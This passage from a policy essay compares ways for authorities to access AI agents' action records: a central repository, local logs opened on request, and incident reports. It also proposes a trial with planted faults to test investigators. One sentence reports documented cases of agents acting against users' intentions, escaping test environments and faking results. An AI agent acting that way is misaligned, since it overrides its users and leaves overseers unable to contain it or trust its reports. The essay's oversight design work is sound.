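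A repository would also hold a copy that neither the agent nor its deployer could change. Staff could search it without a company's permission or knowledge. The records would survive if the company went bankrupt, and the repository could compare both sides' records automatically.

Storing the records would be fairly easy. If ten million agents each took 100 actions a day on other organisations' systems, and only one side reported each action, the repository would receive a billion records a day, about 19 times what the EU's derivatives repositories receive. At 500 bytes per record, a day's records would take up 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a single hard disk. Making sense of the records would be harder, as the CFTC found with far fewer.

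Privacy is a stronger objection. Most derivatives are contracts between firms, but agents also book doctors' appointments and buy medicines for ordinary people. A record without any prompts could still reveal that someone's agent pays a fertility clinic every month. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A new law could provide a legal basis for a repository, but judges would still ask whether the law was proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store details of everyone's calls and emails, though not their content. One of the court's objections was that the directive covered people with no link to any crime.

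A repository would also be a valuable target for thieves and spies. In its guidance on agent security, which Bengio and colleagues cite, Google warns that attackers can target logs because they may contain users' inputs and other sensitive details. A breach at the repository would expose more people than a breach at B, because the repository would hold records about every reporting company's customers.

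### The case for local logs

Alternatively, each company could keep its own records in the common format and open them when an authority asks, so nobody would have to build a large new database. Companies already need logs to run their systems, so the extra cost would come mainly from adopting the format and answering requests. The authority would see only the records relevant to its inquiry, which is easier to justify under the GDPR.

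An authority could still search for patterns if each company stored its own log. It could send every company the same question, such as how many payments by version 8 of B's agent exceeded their mandates. Each company would search its own log and return only a number. This requires the common format, because otherwise each company would have to work out for itself what "exceeded its mandate" means in its records.

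The main weakness is that the authority depends on the company it is investigating, which may stall, delete records, or claim they are trade secrets. If the company sent the authority a hash of its records each day, the authority could detect later changes. The law would also have to let the authority issue a preservation order within hours, before the two sides argue about who may read the records.

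Recent agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators show how access on request can work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators read this material and publish evidence and conclusions.

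METR had set out its own terms the day before. The company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company has done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what is missing. These terms soon mattered for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and readers know this from the report. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

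An earlier type of review had the opposite problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had learned few secrets. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is.

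All of this access is voluntary, so companies can offer less. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. The law could separate a public authority's right to read records from its right to publish them. A company could then object to the publication of a trade secret, but not to an investigator seeing it.

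These examples concern research plans and training methods, which are much more sensitive than a record of who paid whom. Disputes over action records should be easier to settle. They would also be easier to avoid if the authority asked for information in stages:

1. The identifiers, times and outcomes of the actions in question.
2. The full core records, including the mandates.
3. The prompts, reasoning traces and system documents for those actions.
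4. Access to the model itself, for the most serious cases.

The last stage resembles a proposal from METR. According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers could offer such access on their own premises, so that the model never leaves the building.

Anyone who gets access to the records also has to protect them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff refer to unreleased models by code names. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An authority would need similar precautions and a log of which staff opened which records. People and companies affected by an action should also be able to see the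 records that concern them. The furniture maker's manager could then find the overcharge without involving an authority.

### The case for incident reports alone

The simplest arrangement is to ask companies to report only serious incidents, without requiring them to share logs routinely. It is also the cheapest and least intrusive, and governments already have laws to build on. A good report can explain why an incident happened, which may be unclear even from a million action records. Investigators can spend their time on cases where something went wrong instead of on routine agent actions such as bookings.

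Ezell and colleagues propose that companies attach redacted logs to their reports, or only the parts that contain nothing sensitive. To show why this detail matters, they cite two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm. The vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. A database that records only the vehicle and the harm would make these look like the same failure.

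This arrangement depends on companies noticing their incidents, and Anthropic took months to notice the false visa applications. Reports also leave out the number of actions that went well. If one company reports 20 incidents and another reports five, the first may have worse agents, more agents or staff who check more carefully. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings.

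In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related criticism of the plans for outside auditors that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Common records would help with narrow claims, such as B's statement that the surcharge affected 60 customers. They would do little to settle Cotra's main concern, whether people could lose control of AI systems.

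### The arrangements compared

| | Central repository | Local logs, opened on request | Incident reports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume sent to the authority | Every action | A daily hash and the requested records | One report for each known incident |
| Privacy and trade secrets | The authority holds data on everyone | The authority sees what it asks for | The company chooses most of what to reveal |
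| Security | One large target, but beyond the agent's reach | Many smaller targets, some of them poorly defended | A small target that may describe unfixed weaknesses |
| Cost | Probably the highest | Moderate | The lowest, apart from investigations |
| Speed | Minutes, once the data have arrived | Hours to weeks, depending on the company | Nothing until the company notices |
| Patterns across companies | Easiest to find | Possible if companies answer the same question | Visible only among reported cases |

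Local logs seem the best starting point for most agents. Most of the investigations described earlier stalled because an outsider could not identify the agent's operator or connect one company's records to another's. Shared identifiers and a right to ask for records would solve much of this problem without requiring a copy of every record. The authority would still need incident reports to know where to look.

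A central repository is easier to justify in a few areas where harm can build up across many companies before any of them notices. Agents that trade in financial markets are one example, and regulators there already collect most of the data. Starting with local logs also leaves the option of adding a repository later. If companies already use the common format, an authority can require them to send it some records, but it would be hard to take data back from a repository that proved too intrusive.

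### A trial with planted events

Dealers had already paid for reporting systems and the rules had taken effect when CFTC staff discovered that they could not find the London Whale's trades. A trial could check for the same problem in agent records before any law required those records. An independent team would plant known events in real logs and see whether the authority's staff could find them.

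Suppose six companies from different industries keep records in the common format for three months. The planting team uses test accounts and small sums that it later refunds. It adds 60 faults, including:

- a payment above its mandate
- a record deleted from one company's log
- a charge that a service took twice
- an order that passed through three companies' agents
- a faulty software version that three companies use

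The team could base other events on real cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

The logs should also contain some harmless events that look suspicious, such as an unusually large but properly authorised payment. Otherwise, staff who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Before the trial, the planting team would deposit a hash of its list of events so that it could not secretly change the list later.

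In the first round, staff would get a tip for each event, such as a customer's complaint with a date and an amount. They would have to find out who was responsible, what happened, who had authorised it and who else it affected. In the second round they would get no tips. The difference matters because explaining a known case is easier than spotting an unknown one, as with Archegos.

Three separate teams could look for the same 60 events, one using a central copy of all the records, one using the right to request local logs, and one using only incident reports. The planners would compare how many events each team found, how many false alarms it raised, how long it took and how much personal data it saw. Giving each team a different 20 events would make the results too imprecise. A team that found 15 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate from 53% to 89%, while finding 45 of 60 would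 narrow that range to between 63% and 84%.

The results would also help estimate how many real faults the team missed. Suppose a team finds 45 of the 60 planted events, or 75%, and also finds 12 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 16, and the team missed about four. Real faults may well be harder to find, because the planting team can only plant what it has thought of.

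Companies that volunteer for a trial probably keep better logs than most, so its results would be better than those most companies would get. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success. If well-prepared companies and staff with a tip could not trace a €450 overcharge, a law requiring the same records from everyone would not help, and the planners would have to change the schema or the access rules and repeat the trial.
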